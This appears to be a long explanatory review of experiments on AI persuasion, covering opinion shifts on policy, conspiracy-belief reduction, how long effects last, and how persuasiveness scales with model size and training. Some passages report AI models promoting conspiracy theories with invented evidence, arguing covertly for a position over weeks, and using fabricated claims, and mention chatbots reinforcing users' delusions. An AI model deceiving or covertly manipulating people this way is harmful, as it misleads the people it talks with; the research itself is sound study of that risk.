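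A conversation lets an AI answer objections, which a written text can't do. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 Americans short texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after reading the text for at least 45 seconds.

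The researchers wanted to know which kinds of training make a model persuasive. They first trained a small open model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They made a second version by training it on examples of persuasive arguments, and a third by also training it to prefer the more persuasive argument in a pair. Other participants read either a text by GPT-4 (an older OpenAI model) or a neutral text.

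Training on persuasive examples raised the average change in agreement from 0.10 to 0.18 on the researchers' rating scale, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The extra training on pairs added almost nothing. Although the researchers had tailored GPT-4's texts to each reader, those texts changed people's views no more than the neutral text did.

The effect of each kind of text also depended on readers' initial attitudes. For example, the benefit of training on persuasive examples was 0.15 among people who started with low agreement, but only 0.02 among those who started with high agreement. This resembles the British results, and the reason could again be that people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale.

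But initial agreement here means a person's average over all ten statements. Someone who strongly agrees with five and strongly disagrees with the other five gets the same average as someone neutral on all ten. The finding therefore doesn't show that people moved further on the particular statements they opposed. Some of the detailed results also contradict each other. In one analysis, GPT-4's effect compared with the neutral text shrinks as initial agreement rises, and in another it grows. The experiment is reasonable evidence that starting attitudes matter, but poor evidence about how they matter.

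### Whether anyone dug in

None of these experiments found that people on average moved away from the AI's position when it argued against their views. This was true even of groups that might have been expected to become more opposed, such as Trump voters who heard praise for Harris and partisans who had to defend their side in a quarrel.

The voter experiments are especially informative because they name the candidates. Coppock's evidence that opposing groups move in the same direction excludes messages about who supports a position, since these can push the other party's voters away. Everyone in the American experiment knew which parties Harris and Trump belonged to, but each candidate's opponents still moved toward that candidate when the AI supported them.

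An average shift toward the AI's position can include people who moved away from it. Suppose 80% of opponents move 18 points toward the position and the other 20% move 7 points further away. The average shift is still 13 points toward it. The 48% conversion rate doesn't rule out movement away from the AI's position either, because it doesn't measure how the other 52% changed.

People annoyed by an argument might also leave before researchers measure their opinion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 5% or fewer of the people matched with a partner failed to give a final answer, so any group that left with hardened views would have to be small.

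Most of the chatbots were also polite. Nature Asia notes that the AI in the voter experiments had instructions to be respectful and to acknowledge people's views. An AI that insulted people might well make them hold their views more strongly, but a capable persuader would have no reason to insult them unless it wanted that effect.

### Answers given to please the researcher

Participants who think the researcher wants them to change their minds may say they have, even if they haven't. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It could have influenced the results of the voter experiments, since participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the British experiments, participants who had just spent 14 minutes hearing the case for a proposal could probably guess why they were being asked the same questions again.

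A control group that chats about something neutral doesn't show how much people overstate their agreement out of politeness, because its members have no new position to agree with. But comparing AI with human persuaders helps a good deal. If politeness added 4 points to the ratings of everyone who had just heard an argument, AI's true effect would be 9 points instead of 13, and the debaters' would be about 4 instead of 8. AI would still lead by about 5 points, unless people are more eager to please a more impressive persuader.

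Other evidence suggests that much of the shift is real. Zhu and colleagues hid the purpose of their study, and people still moved toward the opposing side. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again months later, when participants had little reason to be polite about the conversation, and still found a small effect.

They also tested whether people would give up money. Participants received a £1 bonus after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had already raised more than £800,000 for this charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to AI, and those who donated gave more.

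The donations suggest that AI's persuasiveness isn't just a matter of people giving polite answers to a questionnaire, although some may have donated to please the person or machine that asked. They are weaker evidence that AI can reverse opinions, because most people presumably already approved of helping children and AI mainly had to get them to act on that view. The experiment may therefore show how well AI can strengthen a commitment, an effect that attitude ratings often miss.

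### Who took part, and what they argued about

All of the British listeners had signed up for paid online studies, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never choose such a conversation may respond differently. They may be harder to persuade, or they may leave. If only one in ten opponents would talk to a persuasive AI for 14 minutes without being paid, and the conversations worked as well as they did in the experiment, the average shift among all opponents would be about 1.3 points. David Rand, a senior author on the voter study, told Waldron that it is hard to get people to engage with the chatbots at all.

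The issues probably made persuasion easier too. Champion debaters had picked the British proposals as the ones they could argue for best, and policy proposals are rarely central to people's lives. The much smaller shifts among American voters suggest that opinions people have held for years or share with their friends and family would also be harder for AI to change. AI has had some success in changing conspiracy beliefs, which are a partial test of this.

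The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater because the listener already trusts them, and an AI that someone had relied on for a year might be more persuasive than one they had just met. Participants also didn't hear from a rival persuader or have time to talk to friends before they gave their final answers. The experiments measure the effect of one side making its case once, and later conversations with the same AI could add to that shift or have no further effect.

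## Beliefs held firmly, and how long a change lasts

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of AI persuasion than policy proposals, which few people care deeply about. Many psychologists have argued that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy a need to feel in control, certain or special. If so, evidence against a theory should do little to weaken belief in it.

### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

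*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the first large test. Each American participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, along with their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated it 50 or higher. The AI, instructed to respond to the participant's own evidence, then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

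Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Both drops are roughly 20% of people's starting belief. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months, and belief had not detectably risen. The effect remained even under the assumption that the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up had gone back to their original belief.

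A 20% drop takes someone from 80 to 64, so most participants became less confident in their theory but still thought it was more likely true than false.

The published numbers also contained errors, and in June 2026 the journal Science warned readers about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and rough size. In September they added a correction to the study's public archive, *Data from* (2024). They again report a drop of about 20% that lasted two months, now among 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk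 conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, who helped make the backfire effect famous, and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

In the second of two new experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the original team also repeated the procedure with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points in the control group. Of the people who began above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The 23% figure is about half the rate at which AI converted opponents of British policy proposals, though many of those opponents may have started closer to the midpoint.

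Other methods of reducing conspiracy beliefs generally have modest effects, according to a meta-analysis that Dolan (2026) describes in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*.

### The most committed believers

An average could hide a group of people who never move, so the researchers also looked at the participants most attached to their theory. In 2024, people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by 5.8 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 11. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 9.8 points among people who rated their theory as very or extremely important and by 14.7 points among everyone else, a gap that could be due to chance. They also asked whether friends and family shared the belief, and it fell by 7.3 points among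 the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement.

Commitment seems to make persuasion harder but not impossible, at least among people willing to discuss their theory in a paid study.

Belief in election fraud is a useful case because it is tied to a party. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue with Republicans who endorsed fraud claims about the 2020 US presidential election. Across two experiments with 1,802 people, the AI weakened these beliefs more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong did. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring them to people's information. The strongest deniers' beliefs weakened the most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to weaken.

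This is a real shift away from a partisan belief, but not from the party. Someone can stop believing that officials forged ballots in Georgia and still vote Republican for the same reasons as before.

### People who could go either way

In these experiments the AI argued against theories that were mostly false, so it usually had the better evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI needs that advantage. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against that theory.

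The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in the theory started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI attacked it. The difference between the sizes of these two changes was small enough to be chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That rose to 99% after the AI supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the AI corrected the false claims.

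Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while only 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far toward it. Promotion made many people a little more credulous, while debunking led a smaller number to drop the theory almost entirely.

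On average, the corrections more than reversed the rise in belief. In the first experiment they lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it began. But people received the correction minutes after the lie and were told at the same time that the AI had misled them. Someone an AI misleads at home may hear no correction for months, or may hear it from a source they distrust.

Telling the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments helped more directly. With this instruction, it could raise belief in a theory by just 4.6 points but still lower it by 11. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than without this instruction but still had some effect, because it could select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

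A developer can also build this restraint into a model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to raise belief in a theory, it usually refused or argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

These findings all concern people who started in the middle, so the AI was mostly shaping a belief rather than reversing or hardening a settled one. Costello and colleagues chose such people deliberately, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion, and comparing the two groups would have confused those differences with the effect of the arguments.

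We can use Bayes' rule to estimate roughly how much a person's starting belief matters. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a rise from 55% to about 69% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The same evidence would move a firm sceptic from 5% to 9% and a firm believer from 95% to 97%. Real sceptics might move even less, since many already know the counterarguments and would think less of an AI that defended a theory they found absurd.

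The missing experiments are therefore those in which an AI tries to persuade firm sceptics of a conspiracy theory or to entrench firm believers. Costello and colleagues name both as next steps. Entrenchment matters more for the direction of opinion change, and cases of chatbots reinforcing their users' delusions suggest that entrenchment can happen.

### Facts, feelings and loyalties

Firm beliefs differ in what could change them. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked usually has reasons, such as that the flag seems to wave in a vacuum, and an AI can explain what is wrong with each of them. But someone who thinks abortion is wrong may have no factual error to correct.

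The results of *Just the Facts* fit this distinction. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference. Neither did calling the conversation a debate, halving the length of the AI's replies, or asking the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. But when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, it used more stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard conversation.

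These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may still matter a little. The result doesn't seem to depend on people knowing that they're talking to an AI, though. In *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, the AI was no less effective when the researchers described it as a human expert. The AI also weakened poorly supported beliefs that had nothing to do with conspiracies.

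By contrast, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that deep canvassing reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In their Miami study, published in 2016, canvassers spent about ten minutes asking voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have had similar experiences. The result was especially welcome because Broockman and Kalla had recently helped expose an earlier canvassing study that used fabricated data.

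Kalla and Broockman then tested canvassing with and without an exchange of personal stories in a 2020 study. When canvassers gave voters only arguments about unauthorised immigrants, attitudes did not change. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, attitudes improved slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted at least four months.

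So arguments accounted for most of the reduction in conspiracy beliefs, but had no detectable effect on prejudice until canvassers added stories. This is roughly what we would expect if a conspiracy belief depends on supposed facts and a prejudice depends more on how someone feels about a group. But few of the canvassers could have known as many relevant facts as an AI, so an AI that argued about immigration for ten minutes might reduce prejudice even without stories.

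Prejudice can also rest on false claims. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported a study in which an AI used facts to argue against antisemitic conspiracy theories. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that belief in the theories fell durably and that people came to view Jews more favourably. This is encouraging evidence that facts can weaken a prejudice by removing some of its support, but it is weaker evidence about people whose dislike of a group doesn't depend much on factual claims.

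People's factual beliefs about a topic can change while their values stay the same, as happened with opponents of the death penalty in Guess and Coppock's experiment. An AI could correct every factual mistake a person makes about capital punishment without changing their position on it.

Party loyalty seems to resist AI persuasion more than conspiracy beliefs do, judging by how little American voters moved toward the presidential candidate they opposed. People can abandon a conspiracy theory if they learn that its evidence is bad, but they have many separate reasons to support a party and can lose one or two without losing the rest.

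Religious persuasion is even harder to test. Religion combines claims about the world with values, habits and a community, and a person who leaves may lose friends or damage a marriage. None of these experiments tried to change anyone's religion, and a ten-minute conversation would be a poor test because people who convert often do so after months or years among believers. That is more like having an AI companion than taking part in a survey experiment.

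### How quickly a shift fades

Most shifts in opinion shrink after the conversation ends, probably for several reasons. People forget the arguments, and their friends and usual news sources keep making the case for the old opinion. If someone agreed partly to please the researcher, that part of the shift may disappear afterward. In Zaller's account of survey answers, a conversation brings new considerations to the front of a person's mind, and others replace them within a few weeks.

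*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how long changes of opinion on British political issues lasted, in experiments with 76,977 people. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. The effect faded much more than in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, where it had not detectably changed after two months.

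Changes in belief about conspiracy theories may last longer than changes in views on policy, because people can forget why a piece of evidence was wrong and still remember that it was. They may also hear few new arguments about the theory afterwards, whereas a voter who has been persuaded to support a tax will probably hear from its opponents again within the week.

A lasting change in one belief may not spread to others. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes experiments on whether AI can counter theories about recent events before people become attached to them. In one, an AI argued against theories about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that, a month later, participants' average belief in theories about another shooting was not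 detectably lower than the control group's. A more sensitive analysis found that about 12% of each person's change in belief about the Kirk theories had carried over to theories about the other shooting, and 19% to other popular theories. To protect people from conspiracy theories, an AI would have to argue against most of them separately.

### If the AI keeps coming back

A persuader that talks to the same person every week doesn't need each shift to be permanent. Suppose someone who opposes a policy rates it 20 out of 100, and each conversation moves their rating an eighth of the remaining distance to 100. The first conversation raises it to 30. Between conversations, it drifts back toward 20. The table compares what the rating would be after a year. Where conversations are repeated, the rating is measured just after the latest one.

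| Conversations | Share of a shift that survives a month | Rating after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One only | 40% | 20 |
| One a month | 40% | 35 |
| One a week | 40% | 54 |
| One a month | 100% | 84 |

If shifts fade, repeated conversations raise the rating only until it falls as much between conversations as each one raises it. Weekly conversations would turn this opponent into a lukewarm supporter, but only while they continued. A month after the last one, the rating would be down to 34. If shifts don't fade, even occasional conversations can eventually produce a committed supporter.

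The most doubtful assumption is that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first. The AI may run out of new arguments, or the person may get bored. But trust may also grow over the year and make later conversations work better.

There is little evidence on the effect of repeated persuasion. Velez and colleagues had an AI assistant covertly argue for or against a universal basic income over eight weeks. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single open conversation. But the assistant argued only when an opening came up in conversation. Even among the participants with the most openings, at least 30% never heard it argue its side. The experiment therefore tested occasional hints, and a weekly argument about the same subject could have a very different effect.

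Fading also affects the balance between changing opinions and reinforcing them. Between conversations with an AI, people's friends and news sources reinforce movement toward what they already think and weaken movement away from it. In the earlier example, the AI moves people 12 points when it opposes their opinion and 4 points when it agrees with them. Measured immediately, its effects balance if it opposes people in a quarter of its conversations. Suppose that after a month only 40% of the 12-point movement remains, or 4.8 points, but all of the 4-point movement does. The AI would then have to oppose people in about 45% of its conversations to avoid reinforcing their opinions overall.

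That calculation assumes that reinforcement doesn't fade, and none of these experiments measured whether agreement lasts longer than opposition. For false beliefs that evidence can undo, movement away from them may last just as long, in which case a quarter would still be enough.

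## Whether persuasion gains shrink as AI systems improve

By mid-2026, AI could shift people's opinions on policy by about 13 points in 15 minutes. How much further a stronger system could shift them depends partly on whether persuasion has diminishing returns, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the one before.

The claim that persuasion gains shrink as AI systems improve can mean three things. The first is that making a language model ten times larger adds little to its persuasiveness. The second is that as a persuader improves, by whatever means, each improvement changes listeners' opinions less than the last. The third is that there is a limit to how much anyone could change people's attitudes in a given time. Most of the evidence is about model size. We can learn little from it about the other two claims, because developers can also make a model more persuasive by training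 it differently or giving it better instructions.

### Single messages from small and large models

The first large test found sharply diminishing returns to size. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write 720 short messages about ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, they asked 25,982 Americans how much they agreed with one of the policies. Most had first read a message in favour of it. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best available. Their makers kept the sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

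A model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved readers by 5.8 points, and a tenfold increase in size added about 2.9. This implies diminishing returns, because adding 9 billion parameters to a 1-billion-parameter model gains about 2.9 points, but gaining another 2.9 takes 90 billion more.

Gains seemed to level off even faster among the largest models. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those by human writers. An S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, fitted the results slightly better than the steady gain per tenfold increase in size. This curve implies a further gain of only 1.25 points for a model with 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the assumed size of the largest ones.

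Persuasion gains may shrink because the best models already do the basics well. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message from 0 to 3 for being legible, on topic and on the correct side of the issue. Small models often failed these tests. Once the researchers adjusted for the scores, larger models were no longer detectably more persuasive. The best models already had perfect scores, so a bigger model couldn't become more persuasive by raising its score. But the researchers couldn't assign the scores at random, so something else that comes with size may explain why larger models were more persuasive.

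The experiment was also a poor test of how persuasive large models can be, because a 200-word message holds only a few arguments and the reader can't raise an objection. The benefit of model size also varied by issue. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported that size helped less with affirmative action, where messages had small effects, than with veterans' healthcare, where they had large ones. The gains may have been similar as a proportion of each issue's average effect.

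### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, extended the research from single messages to conversations. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models tried to persuade participants on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. A conversation shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers also varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about the listener to compare how much each affected persuasion.

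| Change | Extra shift in opinion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing in training, all models | 1.6 |
| Ten times the computing, models with identical later training | 1.8 |
| Ten times the computing, models with companies' own later training | 0.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, companies' models | 0.6 |
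| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The cleanest estimate of how much model size adds to persuasion is 1.8 points, because it comes from models that the researchers had given the same conversational training. Among models that companies trained further themselves, using secret methods that differ from model to model, the estimated gain is 0.3 points, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9.

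The companies' methods clearly matter. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version, although outside estimates put both at the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried training models to be more persuasive. Having open models imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. They got better results by training a separate model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much each possible reply would persuade the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Companies' models gained much less, perhaps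 because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with instructions for each of seven specific strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Deep canvassing and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction.

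Changes that made a model more persuasive usually also led it to make more factual claims. The researchers extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. Across strategies, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that these changes produced. The researchers assigned strategies at random, so differences between listeners can't explain the pattern. But a strategy that adds facts may also change a model's tone or the length of its replies, which could also affect persuasion.

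Accuracy often suffered. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it wasn't, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of true claims to make. Yet false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

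The 16-point shift from the most persuasive AI in these experiments comes from the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most effective. The average across all conditions was 9.4 points. In those 500 conversations, the AI made 22 claims per conversation instead of about six, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

### Extending the line to stronger systems

The fitted gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing makes it easy to calculate what a larger system would achieve. The newer GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points. If a system has *c* times as much computing behind it, the line implies

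shift = 11.8 + 1.59 × log₁₀(*c*),

where log₁₀(*c*) is the number of tenfold increases. The last column of the table allows for uncertainty in the 1.59, which could plausibly be as low as 1.07 or as high as 2.13.

| Computing compared with GPT-4o | Implied shift (pp) | Plausible range (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 13.4 | 12.8 to 13.9 |
| 100 times | 14.9 | 13.9 to 16.0 |
| 1,000 times | 16.5 | 15.0 to 18.2 |
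| 1 million times | 21.3 | 18.2 to 24.5 |

At this rate, doubling GPT-4o's persuasive effect would take about 25 million times as much computation. This makes AI far more persuasive than today's seem unlikely, but the calculation is a poor guide to how persuasive far stronger systems would be.

Successive AI systems differ in more than the amount of computing used. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, a gain that corresponds to about 160 times as much computing on the fitted line. OpenAI achieved it in seven months, apparently without making the model larger.

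Curves that fit existing systems about equally well can also give different forecasts for future ones. In the single-message study, a power law (a curve that keeps rising, but ever more slowly) fitted the data almost as well as the S-shaped curve. When each curve was used to predict the results of models left out of the fit, the average error was 1.51 for the power law and 1.40 for the S-shaped curve. Yet the power law implies that much larger models would gain perhaps 5 points, compared with 1.25 under the S-shaped curve.

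The line also covers only short text conversations with strangers. It would not show how persuasive a future system could be if it could plan its influence over a person for months.

The line could also overestimate future gains. It rises without limit, but ratings stop at 100, so the actual trend must eventually flatten. Hackenburg and colleagues add that developers may be unable to keep increasing computing power, that psychology may limit how far people can be persuaded, and that few people may be willing to sustain long, demanding political conversations outside a paid study.

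### Newer models and older comparisons

Later experiments give a rough check on whether progress has stalled. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The issues were a federal minimum wage of $15 and cheaper state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured how much each model increased the share of people who agreed with the position it argued for, so their results aren't comparable with average shifts on an opinion scale.

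In August, the chatbots raised support for cheaper tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 14. The chatbots also raised opposition to the higher minimum wage by 14 points. An advertisement would have raised it by about 6, according to an estimate that Chen and colleagues adapted from an earlier study they ran with other researchers. Older Claude models did no better than advertisements in that study, so models seem to have become more persuasive between the two studies.

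In November, the AI always argued against the participant's existing view.

| Model | Effect when arguing for a policy to its opponents (pp) | Effect when arguing against a policy to its supporters (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Each model was roughly twice as effective when arguing for a policy as when arguing against it. The models may be better at arguing for liberal positions, or the people who opposed these two policies may have been easier to move than the people who supported them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants' own views determined which side they heard.

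These results also cast some doubt on the importance of information. Chen and colleagues gave the models the same instructions that had worked best in the British study, which were to supply facts and evidence. The instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 a little more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across 4,790 conversations, opinions moved further when the AI urged the listener to do something, such as sign a petition, but not when it cited more sources and numbers. However, a chatbot may suggest a petition mainly to listeners who are already being persuaded, so the suggestion may result from the change in opinion rather than cause it.

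*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) provides a baseline from older studies of AI persuasion. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, most of them Americans. AI persuaders were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in seven of the 12 comparisons participants read a single message.

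When Hölbling and colleagues added studies to their analysis one at a time by date, AI started out slightly less persuasive than humans and ended about equally persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments of 2025 and 2026, AI beat world-class debaters. The later studies also used more conversations and fewer single messages, which could explain much of this apparent progress. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and study design, but found that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models after adjusting for topic and format. That result rests on only 12 comparisons and five adjustments, so it probably doesn't reflect a real difference between the models.

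### Tailoring the message to the listener

An AI that could find the right argument for each person might persuade people more than a generic message can, but experiments so far support this idea only weakly.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to challenge the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on politics in schools. Some people read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their age, religion, party and other characteristics. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case. A fourth had a "motivational interview", where GPT-4 drew out people's own doubts and supplied no arguments. Opinions typically moved by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points.

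The finding about conversation seems to conflict with the British results, where conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than messages. But Argyle and colleagues checked what GPT-4 had written and found that its core arguments were much the same in every format. If conversation helps mainly by letting an AI supply more information, a conversation that repeats the arguments of a short message should add little. The motivational interview, which supplied no information, was often the least effective approach.

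Other results on tailoring are mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no significant advantage for GPT-4 messages that used personal data. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* describes seven small studies in which ChatGPT wrote effective messages tailored to people's personalities, politics or moral values. The messages covered marketing, health and politics.

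The best-known evidence for tailoring arguments to individuals has become weaker. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, on randomly assigned sides. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few other facts, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing with it more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. They also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with these facts than without them. *Author Correction* (2026), published by the same team in September 2026, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage of tailoring is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 128%.

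In every version of these debates except the one with a personalized AI, people tended to move toward the side they had argued. The researchers had assigned the sides, so many people were moving toward a position that wasn't originally theirs. They may have been persuaded by their own arguments, although the shift looks like backfire and Salvi and colleagues describe it that way.

Most of these studies are consistent with a small benefit from tailoring, such as the 0.4 points in the British experiments. An effect that small would usually go undetected. The studies tested tailoring based on a handful of survey answers. An assistant that had read someone's messages for years would know far more about them, but nobody has measured how much more persuasive that would make it.

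### How much more a listener can take in

If AI persuades mainly by supplying more information faster, human attention should limit how persuasive it can become. The AI in the debater experiments lost its lead when the researchers slowed it to a human pace. At full speed, it wrote about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about eight of those minutes to read them. Even if that person read for all 14 minutes and never replied, they could take in only about 3,400 words, less than twice what the AI already wrote.

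Extra claims may also persuade less when a conversation already contains many. Slowing the AI removed about 25 claims from each conversation and reduced its effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. The estimate from the earlier British experiments, where conversations contained far fewer claims, was 0.3 points per claim. This comparison is only weak evidence because the experiments covered different issues, but it is what we would expect if people absorb a smaller share of what they read as the number of claims grows.

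A better system could still choose stronger facts instead of more of them. Any limit on how far persuasion can move attitudes must be above what the best human persuaders reached, since AI moved people further. But skill has no natural unit, so the gaps between the human groups and AI can't show whether equal gains in skill have smaller effects as skill increases.

Attention would matter less if other methods of persuasion worked better than giving people information. Short text conversations are a poor test of several of those methods.

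An AI in a long relationship with someone could build trust as well as present arguments. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues tested only occasional hints, and the researchers acknowledge that the choice of model and instructions may help explain its small effect. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test with simulated listeners, stronger models kept improving their scores over six turns of debate, while weaker ones levelled off sooner and sometimes repeated themselves. Another AI awarded the scores, so the test did not measure changes in people's opinions. If people responded similarly, short conversations would understate the advantage of stronger systems.

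None of these experiments tested voice, which could add warmth and urgency. Emotional appeals in text have been less persuasive than facts, but a story may be more persuasive in a familiar voice than when a stranger types it.

Developers could also train a system directly on whether it persuades. Cheng and You (2025) did this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns from a reward. Their 3-billion-parameter model became about as persuasive as much larger ones. But the listeners were again AI models, and the small model may have learned to exploit weaknesses that people don't share. The closest test on real people is Hackenburg and colleagues' method of choosing among drafts. They consider its measured effect a lower bound, because the chatbot could choose only among replies that followed the same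 strategy.

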